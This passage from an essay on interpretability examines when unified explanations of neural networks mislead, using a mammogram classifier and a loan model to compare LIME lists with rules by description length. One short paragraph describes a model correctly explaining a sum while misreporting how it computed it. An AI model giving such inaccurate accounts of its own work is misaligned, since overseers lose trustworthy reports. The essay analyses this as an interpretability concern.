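A system that writes explanations can use such recurring sentences if it scores each candidate fact by how often it helps explain similar questions. Suppose the system finds ten answered questions similar to the one about the nail. If "metals conduct heat" appears in eight of their explanations and "nails hold wood together" in one, the system should prefer the first. Like Kitcher's account, this method rewards facts that people reuse, and it doesn't require anyone to write out argument patterns.

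But the score measures how common a fact is, and an unusual question may need a fact that has never appeared in a similar explanation. If the nail is hot because it is carrying an electric current, the high-scoring fact about conducting heat is true but irrelevant. A high score is a reason to consider a fact, but someone still has to check that the fact makes a difference in that case.

Another problem arises if people read a model's explanation as an account of the model itself. A model can give a correct, unified explanation of why nails get hot even if it chose its answer by matching phrases. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, then writes that it added 6 and 9 and carried the 1. It has correctly explained why the answer is 95, using a rule that works for every sum, but has misdescribed its own calculation. Before judging an explanation, we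 have to decide whether we want it to explain the subject or the model.

### How neat explanations mislead

A surrogate model can be simple because it leaves out what made the network complicated, as with the decision tree that matches 95 of 100 labels. Similarly, the claim that a classifier responds to tissue is simple because it leaves out that the classifier also responds to a scanner's mark.

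A loose label can also mislead by fitting every observation. Suppose a researcher says that a feature represents "importance". If the feature is active at a headline, the researcher can say the headline is important, and if it is active at a comma, that the comma marks an important pause. The label excludes nothing, which makes it a case of the spurious unification that worried Kitcher. Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary is meant to exclude such labels. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. We can't calculate this for "importance", because the label doesn't give us a probability for the next observation.

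In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) compare untested explanations with "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where someone can invent a use for almost any trait. They focus mainly on cases where scientists use a model to learn about the world, such as inferring the features of tumours from a classifier that detects them. They consider an explanation testable only if it is precise enough for us to say what would count against it. They also want tests on new evidence, because the original data may be peculiar in some way that the model has learned.

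They recommend tests that separate an explanation from its rivals, and they measure how well a hypothesis H explains evidence E by

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose we think it equally likely that the mammogram classifier relies on tissue and that it relies on the scanner's mark. Both hypotheses fit the labels so far. We cover the mark on an image labelled "dense" and run the network again. If the tissue hypothesis gives a 95% chance that the label stays the same and the mark hypothesis gives 5%, then seeing it stay the same raises the probability of the tissue hypothesis from 50% to 95%. Its score is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the rival's is −0.9. Running the network on another hundred images from the same scanner, with the mark in place, would have told us much less.

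One of Boge and Mosig's own examples shows why exceptions to a generalisation can be useful. The British navy gave sailors lemons to prevent scurvy from the 1790s, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed for no apparent reason. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper spoiled it, and West Indian limes didn't work as well. "Citrus juice prevents scurvy" was a good generalisation that covered most cases, but the failures showed that something more specific was responsible, which scientists eventually identified as vitamin C.

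People may be inclined to overlook such failures. Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed that people look for unifying patterns when they try to explain what they are learning, and that this is why explaining often helps them learn. If so, explaining should hurt learning when the patterns are unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* with two experiments, one on learning categories of artifacts and the other on learning categories of people. Explaining encouraged learners to seek broad patterns, and it impaired their learning when the patterns had exceptions.

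The experiments didn't involve AI systems, but the same risk plausibly applies to them. If a bank asks its staff to explain how a model treats applicants, they may become more confident in the general pattern and worse at noticing the applicants it doesn't fit. It would be safer to ask them separately to list the cases that surprised them.

### A thousand lists or one rule

Suppose a bank's neural network has accepted or refused 1,000 loan applications, using 20 facts about each applicant. An analyst runs LIME, a program that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input at a time. For each applicant, LIME lists the three facts that mattered most, with a weight for each. A second analyst offers one rule, "Refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income", which matches the network's decisions on 960 of the applications.

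The rule unifies the decisions far better than the lists do. Recording the decisions takes at most 1,000 bits, one for each applicant. The rule has 41 characters, or 328 bits, and identifying each of its 40 exceptions takes about 10 bits, for a total of about 728 bits. Each list takes about 34 bits, 13 to choose three facts in order and 21 for their weights, so all the lists take about 34,000 bits, much more than the decisions they are supposed to explain.

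Before comparing the explanations' lengths, we should find out whether the network uses repayments. We could take 100 accepted applicants whose repayments are just under 40% of their income, raise the figure to just over 40%, and change nothing else. If the network now refuses 90 of them, the rule describes something the network does. If it refuses only 5, the network is probably using something that goes along with high repayments, such as a history of missed ones. The rule would then be a good summary of the network's decisions but an unfaithful explanation of them, and its length of 728 bits wouldn't count in its favour. We should test the lists in the same way. If a list ranks repayments as mattering most for an applicant, changing them should affect the network's score for that applicant more than changing the other facts does.

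If the rule passes, the next step is to read the exceptions. All 40 are applicants that the network refused although the rule would accept them, and 36 of them live in the same postcode district, XY4. We could have found this from the lists, because "postcode" would be at the top of 36 of them, but someone would have had to notice the repetition among 1,000 lists. To test whether the network uses the postcode, we can move those applicants to another district in the data and move others into XY4. If it does, we should add "Refuse if district is XY4" to the rule. The addition takes 200 bits for its 25 characters but removes 36 exceptions, so the total falls from 728 bits to 568. The new explanation is then both more faithful to the network and more unified.

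If only four applicants had come from that district, listing them as exceptions would take 40 bits, while stating a second rule would still take 200. The shorter description would therefore leave them as unexplained exceptions, even if the network refused everyone who lived there. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank discriminates should prefer the longer explanation, which includes the second rule.

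The example suggests an order for the tests. A user should first settle whether they want to explain one decision, the network's general behaviour, or something in the world that the network has learned about. They should then ask what result would count against the explanation, and change the inputs or the network's parts in ways that would distinguish it from rival explanations. Next, they should count the exceptions and judge how serious each one is. They should compare how much the surviving explanations unify only after these steps.

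At that point, unification helps break ties. Suppose one analyst gives a 40% limit for everyone, while another gives a separate limit for each of ten occupations, all between 39% and 41%. If both explanations pass the same tests, we should prefer the single limit. It is easier to check, it depends less on accidents of the sample, and we can use it to predict the limit for an eleventh occupation. We should drop this preference if further tests show that the network treats the occupations differently.

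Unification should count for nothing when someone needs to understand one particular case. A refused applicant wants to know what they would have to change, and their own list, if it is faithful, is more useful than a rule that fits 960 other people. The same is true after a rare failure. Picking out one of the 8,977 test mammograms takes about 13 bits, whether the network's mistake on it was harmless or led a doctor to skip a scan that would have found a tumour. Description length doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does, so investigators should trace what happened with that image even if the explanation never applies to another.
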